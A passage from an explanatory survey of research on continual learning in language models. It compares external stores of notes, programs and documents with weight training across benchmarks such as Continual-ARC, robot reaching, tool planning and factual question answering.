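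*Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026) describes a store of this kind. Each record is a folder containing prompts, code and a description of a skill. For each task, a trained router picks a folder and a frozen language model uses its contents. After a failure, a language model identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites its files, and the system reverts the change if the new version fails an automatic test. On GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of difficult questions, accuracy was 13.7 and 20.8 percentage points higher, respectively, than with a static version of the system. Skills carried over best to new tasks when the store matched the subjects in the benchmark.

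A stored program may work on every new input for its own task and still be useless for a different task. Preserving a skill therefore doesn't necessarily make a system better at learning new ones.

### How Continual-ARC separates the two

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, November 2026) measures both. It uses puzzles from ARC, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another. For example, one rule enlarges every cell into a block, and another draws diagonal lines from the coloured cells. The solver has to infer the rule from demonstrations, each an input grid with its correct output.

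The stream has 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, always with a new input grid, so saving old answers doesn't help. Half the time, a rule returns within five puzzles, but the longest gap is 141 puzzles. Every puzzle has a label identifying its rule, which makes looking up old material easier than in ordinary use.

The system has a budget of 16 points for feedback. It can request up to eight demonstrations, each of which uses 1 point, and every wrong answer also uses 1 point. If it hasn't solved the puzzle after eight wrong answers, it counts as using all 16. A system that requests three demonstrations and makes one mistake before succeeding has used 4 points, or 25% of the budget. A system that remembers the rule perfectly uses none.

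A low cost could simply mean that the model is good at puzzles. Each system therefore also runs with its memory wiped before every puzzle. This is the reset control, and the score is the share of the reset's spending that memory saves:

saving = (reset's budget use − learner's budget use) / reset's budget use.

After the stream, the experimenters freeze the system and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. The seen test has four new inputs for each of the 25 rules. The unseen test has 100 rules that never appeared in the stream. One trained model used 36.0% of the budget on the seen test, compared with 84.0% for its reset, so its saving was (84.0 − 36.0) / 84.0 ≈ 0.57. On the unseen test, the figures were 60.4% and 84.7%, a saving of 0.29.

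### Savings on seen and unseen rules

Lenton and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two models, Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. The simplest memory saves every demonstration the system has obtained and shows it again when the same rule returns, so the system doesn't have to obtain it again. A second system asks the model to write a program, saves the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it first the next time the rule appears.

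The third is prime-agent, a general-purpose agent program that lets the model run code and save notes as it sees fit. In one version, the model gets expert guidance to write a program for each rule, then check, save and reuse it.

The last system trains Qwen with a method called DAgger. Qwen plays the puzzles in prime-agent, and GLM, the teacher, gives its own reply at each point where Qwen had to act. Qwen then trains on those replies. The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. The table gives the savings.

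| What the system keeps | Qwen, seen | Qwen, unseen | GLM, seen | GLM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| A checked program for each rule | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| The agent's own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| The agent's notes, with expert guidance | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

Stores can preserve skills in the narrower sense. The saved programs worked on new inputs, and for Qwen they did at least as well as training the weights. Saved demonstrations helped less because the model had to infer the rule again each time.

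On unseen rules, only weight training gave a clear benefit. The 95% interval for its saving runs from 0.23 to 0.35, while the intervals for all the stores in the table include zero. GLM's unguided notes did show a small saving of 0.08 (interval 0.03 to 0.12) in a larger sample, which covered three runs of the stream with many extra plays of the unseen test.

A solver needs at least one demonstration to learn anything about an unseen puzzle's rule, so even an ideal learner could not reach a saving of 1 on this test. The two columns for each model therefore have different maximum possible values.

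### Notes that the model never read

The poor results for unguided notes came largely from access failures like those in document stores. GLM wrote a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzle types, but prime-agent showed at most six notes at the start of a puzzle, and it selected them before it had information about which puzzle was coming. Rules that already had a note came up again 154 times, and the right note was among those shown only 40 times.

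The notes helped when they reached the model. In those 40 cases, GLM solved every puzzle and used 10.6% of the budget on average. In the other 114, it used 23.7%, close to the 24.7% it used on returns with its memory wiped.

Two other agent programs, hermes-agent and openclaw, failed for different reasons when Lenton and colleagues ran them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Hermes-agent reliably loaded its saved skills, but these contained general advice that produced no savings. Openclaw never moved a memory into the file it reads at the start of each session. With prime-agent, Luna never marked a note for use beyond the current session, so every new puzzle began with an empty store. With expert guidance, Luna's savings on seen rules at its highest effort setting were 0.62 to 0.72 across the three programs.

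These failures come from particular designs, and better defaults could fix many of them. They also make the comparison with weight training incomplete, since Qwen's notes may have failed on unseen rules because they were badly written or because Qwen never read them.

### The same teacher, writing notes or training weights

To close this gap, Lenton and colleagues had GLM write the notes for Qwen. GLM played the whole stream with expert guidance, solved 98% of the puzzles, and saved its programs and demonstrations. Qwen could then use GLM's files when it played.

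When only GLM had the guidance, Qwen opened the relevant program just seven times in the last 50 puzzles of the stream, and its saving on the seen test was 0.01. When Qwen also had the guidance, it opened a program in 30 of the 50. The program gave the right answer in 27 of those cases, but Qwen solved only 17. Its saving on the seen test rose to 0.34.

The researchers came closest to matching weight training when they skipped the search and put all 71 of GLM's saved files, about 89,000 tokens, into Qwen's prompt for every puzzle. The saving on seen rules rose to 0.64, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.57 for trained weights. On unseen rules the saving was 0.02, and weight training did better by 0.27 (interval 0.19 to 0.35).

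This comparison holds the student, the teacher and the stream constant, and lack of access to the files can't explain the result, because they were always in the prompt. But it doesn't equalise the amount of teaching. Qwen was trained on 21,047 of GLM's replies, written for situations Qwen had encountered. They totalled 21.3 million tokens, about 240 times as much text as the files. The replies also included GLM's reasoning, while the files were mostly finished programs and demonstrations. Part of the advantage of training may therefore come from seeing far more examples of how to solve puzzles than any prompt could hold.

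GLM also wrote Qwen a 1,784-token letter containing the advice it judged most helpful, including advice for new puzzles. With the letter, Qwen's saving on unseen rules was −0.05. Evidently, either good general advice was not enough for a model of Qwen's size, or GLM couldn't put its knowledge into words.

### What the weight training taught

Some of what Qwen learned was how to write replies that prime-agent could interpret as actions, a skill that has little to do with puzzles. Before training, about two thirds of its test puzzles ended because it failed to do this. It solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in prime-agent and 31 in a simple loop without tools. The trained model solved 47 to 52, even though 42% of its unseen puzzles still ended without a readable action.

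The simple loop is therefore a fairer baseline for puzzle-solving ability. Qwen used about 73% of the budget on unseen rules in that loop, so the trained model's 60.4% is a saving of about 0.17 instead of 0.29. Simple habits account for some of the saving. The untrained model guessed before seeing any demonstration on 35% of the unseen puzzles, and the trained model never did. Adding the teacher's page of playing rules to the untrained model's prompt saved 0.09, about a third of the effect of training.

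With more varied experience, from two simultaneous streams covering 50 rules, the saving on unseen rules rose to 0.40. With four streams covering 100 rules it was 0.39, but training longer on the same data raised it to 0.46. The trained model had probably learned something general about the puzzles as well as answers to particular ones.

Lenton and colleagues found that the weight learner also showed no measurable forgetting of rules that hadn't come up for a long time. But every round of training used all the games played so far, which is replay from a complete archive. Its retention therefore also depended on a store of past experience, which it used during training instead of at prediction time.

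The reliance on a stronger teacher model is a more serious limitation. The team also tried to train Qwen from its own successes and failures, and by a form of self-distillation, but neither worked reliably. The result shows that a weaker model can absorb general ability from a stronger one over a short stream, but it gives much less reason to think that a model can gain that ability without a teacher. Training on the stream of 200 puzzles took 263 hours of GPU time and cost about $1,250, including the teacher's replies.

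All the weight training used one small model and the easiest of the three ARC collections. The team repeated GLM's store-based runs under twelve other settings, including different gaps and limits on feedback. The stores always helped with seen rules but gave no consistent benefit on unseen ones. A larger model might make better use of the same store.

### Why building blocks did not help

The programs in these stores were complete solutions, which may be the wrong thing to keep. The stream draws on 400 puzzle types, and the code that generates them uses a shared library of 160 basic operations, such as shifting an object or filling cells. A store of these operations could in principle help with new rules.

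Lenton and colleagues told GLM to save its work as small functions that other programs could reuse. It saved 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs each called just one function that contained its whole solution. The saving on unseen rules was −0.04. The team then gave GLM 131 of the original operations ready-made, but it used them in fewer than one in ten puzzles, and the saving was −0.06.

A store cannot help if the model doesn't use it, so these tests don't rule out the idea. The researchers cite two earlier systems that had more success. DreamCoder, which writes programs, solved progressively harder ARC puzzles by reusing pieces of earlier solutions, and ArcMemo raised a language model's score by storing general concepts. Whether retrieval can help with new tasks may depend mainly on whether the system stores reusable parts and the predictor can combine them.

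### A robot arm that does better with retrieval

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, October 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In its experiment, a simulated robot arm has to come within 5 cm of a cube. Gemma-4-31B, a language model that can process images, receives an image of the scene and outputs a target position. A controller moves the arm there, and the model tries again if necessary.

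After each attempt, the model writes a short lesson. At the start of a new attempt, it retrieves lessons from similar past attempts and the opening camera images from those attempts. The model succeeded in about 49% of attempts with this memory and 22% without it.

Tu trained four adapters for the same model on the attempts made with memory. The adapters learned from the same actions, but the text accompanying those actions differed for each adapter. Tu then tested each adapter for 100 attempts, with and without the store of lessons, and tested the original model with the store. The table gives the number of successes.

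| What the adapter learned to produce | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 25 | 53 |
| Actions and reasoning | 15 | 49 |
| Actions and lesson text | 19 | 55 |
| Actions, reasoning and lesson text | 26 | 53 |
| No adapter | – | 48 |

Attaching retrieval to the second adapter raised its success rate by 34 percentage points with no change to the weights. Tu's main comparison, registered before training began, was instead between the same retrieval system, which succeeded 49% of the time, and the fourth adapter without retrieval, which succeeded 26% of the time, a difference of 23 points. The 34-point result was exploratory, but retrieval also raised the success rates of the other three adapters by 27 to 36 points, in tests Tu registered before running them. With retrieval attached, the model with no adapter did about as well as the models with adapters, so training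 the weights added no detectable benefit.

The evidence that training can't store lessons in the weights is weaker. Training on the lesson text and reasoning as well as the actions raised the success rate by only one point, from 25% to 26%, but with 100 attempts per adapter, a difference had to be at least 14 points to be significant. Tu designed the test to look for a 10-point effect and acknowledges that it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting one. Retrieval and training also used different material, because the retrieved lessons included images and the training text did not.

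### Average corrections and situation-specific ones

Tu's explanation is that training puts the average correction into the weights, while retrieval supplies the correction for a particular situation. If the arm should aim 4 cm further right for half of the cube positions and 2 cm further left for the other half, the average correction is 1 cm to the right. A model that has learned only the average is still off by 3 cm every time, whereas a lesson from a similar position can supply the full correction.

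The first move of each attempt fits this account. The original model placed its first target an average of 10.6 cm to one side of the arm's starting point without memory, and 7.1 cm with memory. All four adapters came close to the with-memory average, at 7 to 8 cm, but their first moves did not vary with the correction that each cube position required. When Tu attached retrieval to the adapters or the original model, the moves did vary with that correction, but only loosely (correlations of 0.29 to 0.49).

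This claim is too strong for weights in general, because a fixed set of weights can respond differently to different inputs, as even the two-weight model does. Tu's adapters were small and trained briefly, on 992 successful steps in the first stage. Learning a correction for every position takes more data than learning one average, and Tu leaves open whether more data or larger adapters would change the result.

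In the Continual-ARC results, trained Qwen saved much more on seen rules than on unseen ones, which suggests that its weights held information about particular rules as well as general habits. Some of its gain on unseen rules does fit Tu's account, since the habits of asking for a demonstration before guessing and writing a readable reply are right for every puzzle.

The two experiments also test different things. Tu's lessons came from the same reaching task, with the cube in other positions. This corresponds to the seen test in Continual-ARC, where stores also did well. Tu did not test whether lessons from one task help with another.

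On a second, harder task, retrieval raised success from 14% to 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This task had its own new store of 100 lessons, compared with 547 in the first experiment. Almost all the attempts that succeeded only with retrieval began close to the target. Tu suggests that the lessons started the arm in a better direction, but that the model lacked the ability to finish from further away.

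Tu cites a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues of agents that operate graphical interfaces, in which facts about the current state and procedures worked better in the prompt, but lessons worked better in the weights. Tu suggests that those lessons were general rules, while the robot's lessons were corrections for particular positions. This would explain why the findings differ, but nobody has tested it directly.

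### Skills that remain in the weights but go unused

A skill stored in a model's weights can also become hard to access. In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails* (October 2026), Qiu, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 100 skills for planning tool use. Given a request, the model had to write a plan that named the right tools, filled in their inputs and linked the steps. The skills were grouped into five families, such as daily life and language, which the model learned one at a time.

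Immediately after ordinary training on the second family, the model got 77% of that family's test plans exactly right. Within eight training steps on the third family, that score had fallen to zero. A model that had failed all 408 test requests got 70% of them right when given the names of the skills each request needed.

Because the names reveal part of the answer, the test also included the original Qwen3-8B, which had never learned the skills. Given the same names, it usually chose the right skill but never got a complete plan right. Most of what the trained model had learned was therefore still in its weights, as in the cases of spurious forgetting described earlier.

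The recovery doesn't last indefinitely. Over the first 20 steps of training on the third family, the score with names supplied fell from 77% to 59%. With another training method, it fell from 85% to zero. Qiu and colleagues conclude that access to a skill fails first and the skill itself erodes later.

Their remedy, Factorized Skill Memory, stores each family of skills in its own adapter, which never changes once trained. A small classifier uses the words of a request to select the adapter to load. The classifier keeps learning as new families arrive, without saving old requests. The system therefore retrieves weights instead of text, and an operator can add or remove one family without changing the others.

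Over two orderings of the five families, the system got 66.0% of plans right. The best comparison method that kept no old examples scored 51.7%, while replay of 100 examples from each earlier family scored 67.9%. The classifier chose the right adapter for 93.4% of requests, and perfect choices would have raised the score to 71.8%. The adapters are frozen, so the four or five points the system lost on earlier families must have come from the classifier having more adapters to choose from.

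Each adapter is about 0.2% of the size of the main model, so adapters take little storage. However, every new adapter starts from the same original model and learns only its own family, so it can't build on what the others learned. The system also loads one adapter per request, which would be a problem if a request needed skills from two families, but the benchmark has no such requests.

### Lessons learned from feedback at work

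*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) studied agents with frozen weights that learned from feedback on their work. The agents served simulated customers of a bank, and all of them could search about 700 policy documents. Access to the facts was not enough to complete the tasks. In earlier published tests, the best models completed only about 40% of these tasks even with the needed documents in the prompt.

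After each conversation, the agent wrote and saved one rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition it knew only whether the outcome had been right, while in another it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Each of the 97 tasks came up four times, with the simulated customer's wording varying. The table gives the average success rate in per cent.

| Agent | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
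|---|---|---|
| Searches the documents only | 6.4 | 24.8 |
| Also learns from verdicts | 10.3 | – |
| Also learns from corrections | 17.0 | 39.7 |
| Uses the other model's saved rules | 28.9 | 31.4 |

The gains came after the first attempt, as we would expect if the rules caused them. When Sonnet learned from corrections, it solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth, while the agent without memory solved roughly the same number each time.

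The first attempts also test whether memory helps with new tasks. Every task had a first attempt before any had a second, so the later ones began with a store full of rules from other tasks. Success on first attempts was still about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks mostly depend on separate rules. The result matches the unseen test in Continual-ARC, where experience stored from some tasks helped little with others.

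Saved rules didn't guarantee lasting success either. When Mistral solved a task after learning from corrections, it solved the same task the next time in 65% of cases. When it learned from verdicts alone, the figure was 88%, but it solved only half as many tasks.

### Moving a skill to another model

The last row of the table shows that written rules transfer between models more easily than trained weights. Tablan and colleagues froze the stores of rules that Mistral and Sonnet had each built from corrections, then gave each model the other's store. Mistral did better with Sonnet's rules than with its own, and Sonnet gained 6.6 points from the rules of Mistral, a much weaker model. An adapter trained for one model generally won't work in another with a different structure, so an operator who changes models has to train it again.

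Portability between models also has limits. Each model read rules about tasks the other had already attempted, often with the correct solution supplied afterwards. In the Continual-ARC experiment, the reader was Qwen, a smaller model, and GLM's notes were almost useless to it until it was told to look for them.

The banking results come from single runs with feedback that was always accurate, and the researchers' company makes the memory system. The researchers didn't train the model's weights on the same feedback, so the experiment can't show which method would have learned more from it.

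## When is it worth updating the weights as well as the store?

An experiment comparing a store with weight training has to give both the same experience. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* comes close by testing eight methods on the same streams, but none of them searches a document store. The prompt-based methods keep the weights frozen and carry a single prompt or set of notes from stage to stage, adding it to every question. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about retrieval.

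### Eight methods under four kinds of change

Most of the tests use Qwen3-8B. GEPA and ACE change only the prompt. GEPA rewrites it repeatedly and keeps the best-scoring versions, while ACE edits a playbook of advice. Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT train on supplied answers, and SDFT also pulls the model towards the predictions of its own earlier version. GRPO and SDPO train the model on its own scored attempts. Cartridges and In-place TTT compress material. Cartridges trains a block of internal vectors that replaces a long prompt, and In-place TTT makes temporary weight changes for each input, much like local adaptation.

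The first stream moved from tool use to financial questions to biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% on the financial questions during their stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Its weights never changed, but each stage rewrote the same prompt, so the prompt suffered the same interference as shared weights. A store with a separate prompt for each subject would have kept the financial one, although the system would then have had to retrieve it. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. The compression methods mostly stayed flat or declined. Each subject required its own answer format, and a right answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the forgetting may have been of answer formats.

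The second stream used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Each of three rounds supplied 500 changed facts, and the tests covered 50 changed and 50 unchanged facts. GEPA had the highest scores on changed facts (F1 of 0.18 in the first round and 0.24 in the third), but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the starting model and retained its knowledge of unchanged facts. Cartridges and In-place TTT had little effect.

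Many of these Wikipedia edits only changed the formatting or order of a list. In a cleaned version of the test, the damage from SDFT disappeared, but neither SDFT nor ordinary fine-tuning learned the new facts. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last round. SDPO started at 0.17, a difference of two or three answers on a 50-question test. The design may also have limited what any method could show. The paper lists the training and test facts separately, and if they don't overlap, a model could learn all 500 training facts and still score no better, because learning one city's twin town doesn't reveal another's.

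In the third stream, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each company's share price would rise in the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on years it had not yet trained on climbed to about 62%, while GRPO got worse, probably because the noisy results often rewarded bad reasoning. But by the end of the stream, at most one untrained year was left, with 50 test reports, so 62% is about 31 correct predictions. Random guessing would get at least that many right about 6% of the time.

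The last test used chains of email tasks in which each step depended on the one before. ACE's playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success from zero to 40.0%. The two methods were tested on different models, so these figures don't show which works better.

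### Changing only a few weights

To limit the damage from fine-tuning, *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) confines the changes to a memory layer, a table of a million slots inside the model. The layer works like a small retrieval system whose records are weights. Each slot has a key and a value, both vectors. For each token, the layer compares the model's internal state with the keys and adds up the values of the best matches.

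Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore train only the values of slots that are unusually active on the new material. The score of slot i is

score(i) = (slot i's share of the lookups in this batch) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1)),

where B is the number of background batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use slot i. Keyword search uses the same kind of rule to give rare words more weight.

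Suppose two slots each receive 1% of the lookups for a new fact. If the first also appears in all 1,000 background batches, its score is 0.01 × log(1) = 0, and training does not change it. If the second appears in only nine of them, its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10) ≈ 0.046. In the main test, the system trained the 500 slots with the highest scores.

In that test, a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its F1 on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 11%. At the same level of learning, the score fell by 71% with LoRA, which trains a small adapter, and by 89% with full fine-tuning. These are relative falls from a low starting point, since runs with learning rates too low to teach the model anything scored only about 0.14 out of 1.

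The keys and the rest of the model stay fixed, so the keys don't drift and earlier questions still reach the same slots. But a fact typically involves 100 to 500 slots and may share some of them with other facts, so an operator can't read or delete it like a record. The method also needs a model with a memory layer. Lin and colleagues consider retrieval the natural solution for facts today. They hope sparse updates will also work for skills such as coding, where it is harder to know what to search for, but they have not tested this.

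### Learning from the model's own answers

Changing the training data can also reduce the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate text that someone else wrote, which may be very unlike its own. In on-policy training, the model writes the answers itself and learns from feedback on them. Those answers are already fairly likely under its current weights, so the updates tend to be smaller.

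GRPO, for example, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

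If all eight of the model's answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. This is a serious problem for new facts, which the model may never produce by chance. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, solve it with GRIN, a method that adds the right answer to the group. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, so a right answer added to eight wrong ones gets 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89. Once the model gets every answer right on its own, the advantage is zero and the added answer has no further effect. On single facts, GRIN did about as well as fine-tuning. It did considerably better on questions that combine facts, such as how old someone was when they took a job.

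On-policy self-distillation replaces the reward with a second copy of the model, the teacher, which has extra information in its prompt. The student answers without that information, then trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), the teacher in SDFT, the method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), receives correct reference material, while the teacher in SDPO receives feedback such as error messages. In both cases, the student learns in its weights what would otherwise have to be in the prompt. This would be consolidation if the extra information came from a store.

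*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on a programming benchmark and then tested its other abilities. SDPO gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than GRPO. Training the model to imitate answers the teacher wrote taught it less and caused more forgetting, which suggests that it matters whether the model writes its own training text.

This experiment covered only one new task, and the evidence on longer sequences is mixed. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) describes self-distillation in continual training as a "powerful yet fragile" signal and finds that it doesn't automatically keep changes small, as reinforcement learning tends to. The eight-method comparison had only three to six training stages. It also used the name SDPO for a different procedure, in which the model learns to prefer its high-scoring answers to its low-scoring ones, so its results are weak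 evidence about the original method.

### Keeping facts out of the weights from the start

A hybrid system needs a rule for what goes into the weights and what goes into the store. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies such a rule before pretraining. A small annotator model marks the phrases in the training text that state facts about the world. The language model's loss leaves these phrases out, so training never directly rewards the model for memorising them. The model instead learns to produce a special marker where a fact is needed. Its internal state at that point is the query, and the system inserts the best match from the store into the text. If nothing in the store is similar enough, the model continues from its weights alone.

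The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by models with 360 million parameters, all trained on the same Wikipedia text.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA (rare subjects) | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 |
| Co-LMLM without its store | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 |

Most of the factual knowledge is evidently in the store, since the scores collapse without it. On tests of general language understanding, Co-LMLM did about as well as the ordinary model. The ordinary model in the table has no retrieval, so its low scores don't show that Co-LMLM is better than adding documents to the prompt. Feldman and colleagues compared Co-LMLM with RAG and found the two complementary.

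This division makes deletion easy. In a test with 200 invented authors, the researchers deleted the records for 5% of the material. The model then behaved as if it had never learned the deleted material, and it kept its other abilities. A method that trained the weights to forget damaged those other abilities.

Updating the model is harder because the store's keys are the model's own internal states. Fine-tuning could therefore cause key drift across the whole store, which holds about 240 million keys for Wikipedia. Feldman and colleagues leave this problem open.

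### Putting new knowledge in a second model

*MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) stores the content of all new documents in the weights of a separate memory model and leaves the main model frozen. A generator turns the documents into questions and answers, including some that combine facts from several passages, and the memory model trains on these. To answer a user, the main model sends the memory model a series of simpler questions and reasons over the replies, without ever searching the documents.

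The table gives accuracy in per cent on a web research benchmark, questions about books and film scripts, and multi-step questions about Wikipedia. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen2.5-32B as the main model, and the second is for Gemini-3-Flash.

| System | BrowseComp-Plus | NarrativeQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 50.7 / 57.0 | 20.6 / 26.6 | 37.5 / 46.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 56.1 / 66.3 | 21.4 / 23.2 | 42.2 / 57.0 |
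| MeMo | 54.2 / 66.7 | 26.9 / 53.6 | 48.3 / 60.2 |
| Right documents supplied | 79.7 / 88.3 | 51.4 / 60.4 | 62.8 / 73.0 |

MeMo did best on the books and scripts, where answers depend on connections across a long text. Irrelevant documents also lowered its score less. When the researchers added one irrelevant document for every relevant one in BrowseComp-Plus, HippoRAG 2 fell from 62.3% to 56.1%, while MeMo stayed at about 54%. But supplying the right documents beat MeMo on every benchmark, so the retrieval systems were limited by their ability to find the text. MeMo's figures also come from its best training epoch, so they may be slightly too high.

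The memory model can still forget, although the main model can't. Quek and colleagues split the NarrativeQA material in half to test what happens when new documents arrive later. Training on the first half and then retraining on everything took about 72 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Training a separate memory model on each half and merging their weights took 48 hours, but accuracy fell from 26.9% to 15.8% with Qwen and from 53.6% to 34.5% with Gemini. The merged model still beat every retrieval baseline with Gemini, but HippoRAG 2 and dense retrieval both did better with Qwen, contrary to the paper's claim that the merged model beats every baseline.

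The benchmark contains only ten books and scripts, which an encoder could index within a minute at 1,000 passages a second. Full retraining takes more compute with every batch, as does re-encoding a whole store. For ten equal batches, Quek and colleagues estimate that repeated retraining would take 1,320 machine-hours and merging would take 240.

A memory module can also sit inside the main model. In *Deep Fusion Memory*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a module to predict the vectors of the passages that a search would have found, then feed the predicted vectors into a frozen model's internal layers. The system does not search when it answers questions. The table shows average scores on six sets of questions after training on about 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

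| Method | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.6 | 22.7 |
| Continued training of all weights | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| LoRA | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| Retrieval of one passage | 23.4 | 20.9 |
| Frozen model with memory module | 27.2 | 26.5 |

Training Qwen directly on the documents lowered its score by about a third. Retrieval also lowered the score, but Wei and colleagues supplied only one passage per question, which is a handicap on the four sets whose questions need several facts.

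### Sending some experience to both

*Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (Bi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces HaMo, which stores a card for every successful example of a task. Each card describes the task, the starting conditions and the strategy. HaMo then selects which of the original examples to use for training an adapter.

To make this choice, the system finds the three nearest neighbours of each new card. A card covers all the cards that have it as a neighbour. The system repeatedly picks the card that covers the most cards not yet covered, and stops when another pick would add little. Suppose card A covers cards 1 to 5, card B covers cards 1 to 4, and card C covers cards 6 and 7. The system picks A and then C, even though B covers more cards than C, because A already covers all of B's cards.

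The prompt contains retrieved cards during training, as it does in use, so the adapter learns to carry out a retrieved strategy in a new situation. The system also replays examples from earlier tasks. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores out of 100 after it learned science experiments, household tasks and online shopping, in that order.

| System | Science | Household | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6 | 44.5 | 45.7 |
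| Store only | 39.4 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
| Training only | 24.6 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| HaMo | 52.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 |

The store alone made little difference. Training alone produced large gains on the later tasks but reduced the science score from 54.0, just after the science stage, to 24.6. HaMo kept its science score at 52.4 and lost only 2.5 points on household tasks.

The version with training only lacked replay as well as the store, so this result supports combining the two less strongly than it appears to. Replay may account for most of the retention, as it did in many of the earlier experiments. Bi and colleagues say that their comparison supports the whole design but does not isolate the effect of the store. HaMo can also still forget. When the order was shopping, science, household, the science score fell from 55.2 to 47.4 after the last stage.

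### Can training make a model ignore what it retrieves?

Fine-tuning the predictor in a hybrid system could make it rely more on its weights and so override correct records from the store.

Evidence from general instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, is fairly reassuring. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared models from three families before and after this training. When the prompt contained a short false statement, the tuned models followed it much less often than the originals and used their own knowledge instead. When a coherent passage supported the same kind of claim, both versions followed it 88% to 100% of the time.

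A model should reject false statements, but it may also reject a recent correction, because that contradicts its weights too. A store that holds bare facts, such as "The mayor is Osei", may therefore be more vulnerable to this error than one that keeps the original news report.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single supplied text at least 94% of the time, even when they were highly confident in a different answer. It also describes earlier work in which an irrelevant passage made models abandon a correct answer in more than 60% of cases. At least with one passage in the prompt, relying too much on bad retrieval may be a bigger danger than ignoring good retrieval.

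These experiments don't cover a model that has just trained on last year's facts and now retrieves this year's. The nearest evidence is Tu's robot experiment, where all four trained adapters did at least as well with retrieved lessons as the untrained model. HaMo's practice of including retrieved cards in the training prompts should also help, although Bi and colleagues did not test its effect separately. After each update, an operator can check whether the model still follows retrieved records by giving it reliable ones that contradict what it learned in training.

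### The cost of each kind of memory

| | External store | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Encode the record once | Prepare examples and train |
| Reading | Search, and process a longer prompt, for every question | No search or added text if the knowledge is in the main model |
| Correcting | Replace or retire the old record, once the system has found it | Train again, with some risk to other knowledge |
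| Deleting | Remove the record and anything derived from it | Train the model to forget, with some risk to other abilities |
| Exact wording | Intact | Hard to guarantee |

The difference in compute between weights and the store is largest when writing new information. In the eight-method comparison, each round of training on 500 examples took up to an hour on eight GPUs. Reading takes more compute with the store, though memory in weights can also take substantial compute to read, as in MeMo, where the main model has to query the memory model several times.

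It is hard to store exact wording in weights because one poorly learned token can spoil a whole passage. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters to reproduce text word for word. A model that always outputs its most likely token is certain to get a token right if it gives that token a probability above 0.5. Below that, another token may be more likely, and the error can disrupt everything after it. Suppose a model gives 199 tokens of a 200-token passage a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one 0.2. The average loss is only about 0.018, yet the passage may go wrong at that one token.

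A store returns the original text, but how much an adapter can reproduce depends on its size and training. In a test with names and telephone numbers, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B reproduced 2% of the entries exactly with the smallest adapter and all of them with one 64 times the size. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 59% at that larger size, which Xu and colleagues raised to 100% by concentrating training on the tokens that were still below the threshold.

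### When consolidation pays

If training and retrieval give equally good answers, updating the weights is worthwhile once the total saved across all uses exceeds the cost of training. That total stops growing when the knowledge goes out of date.

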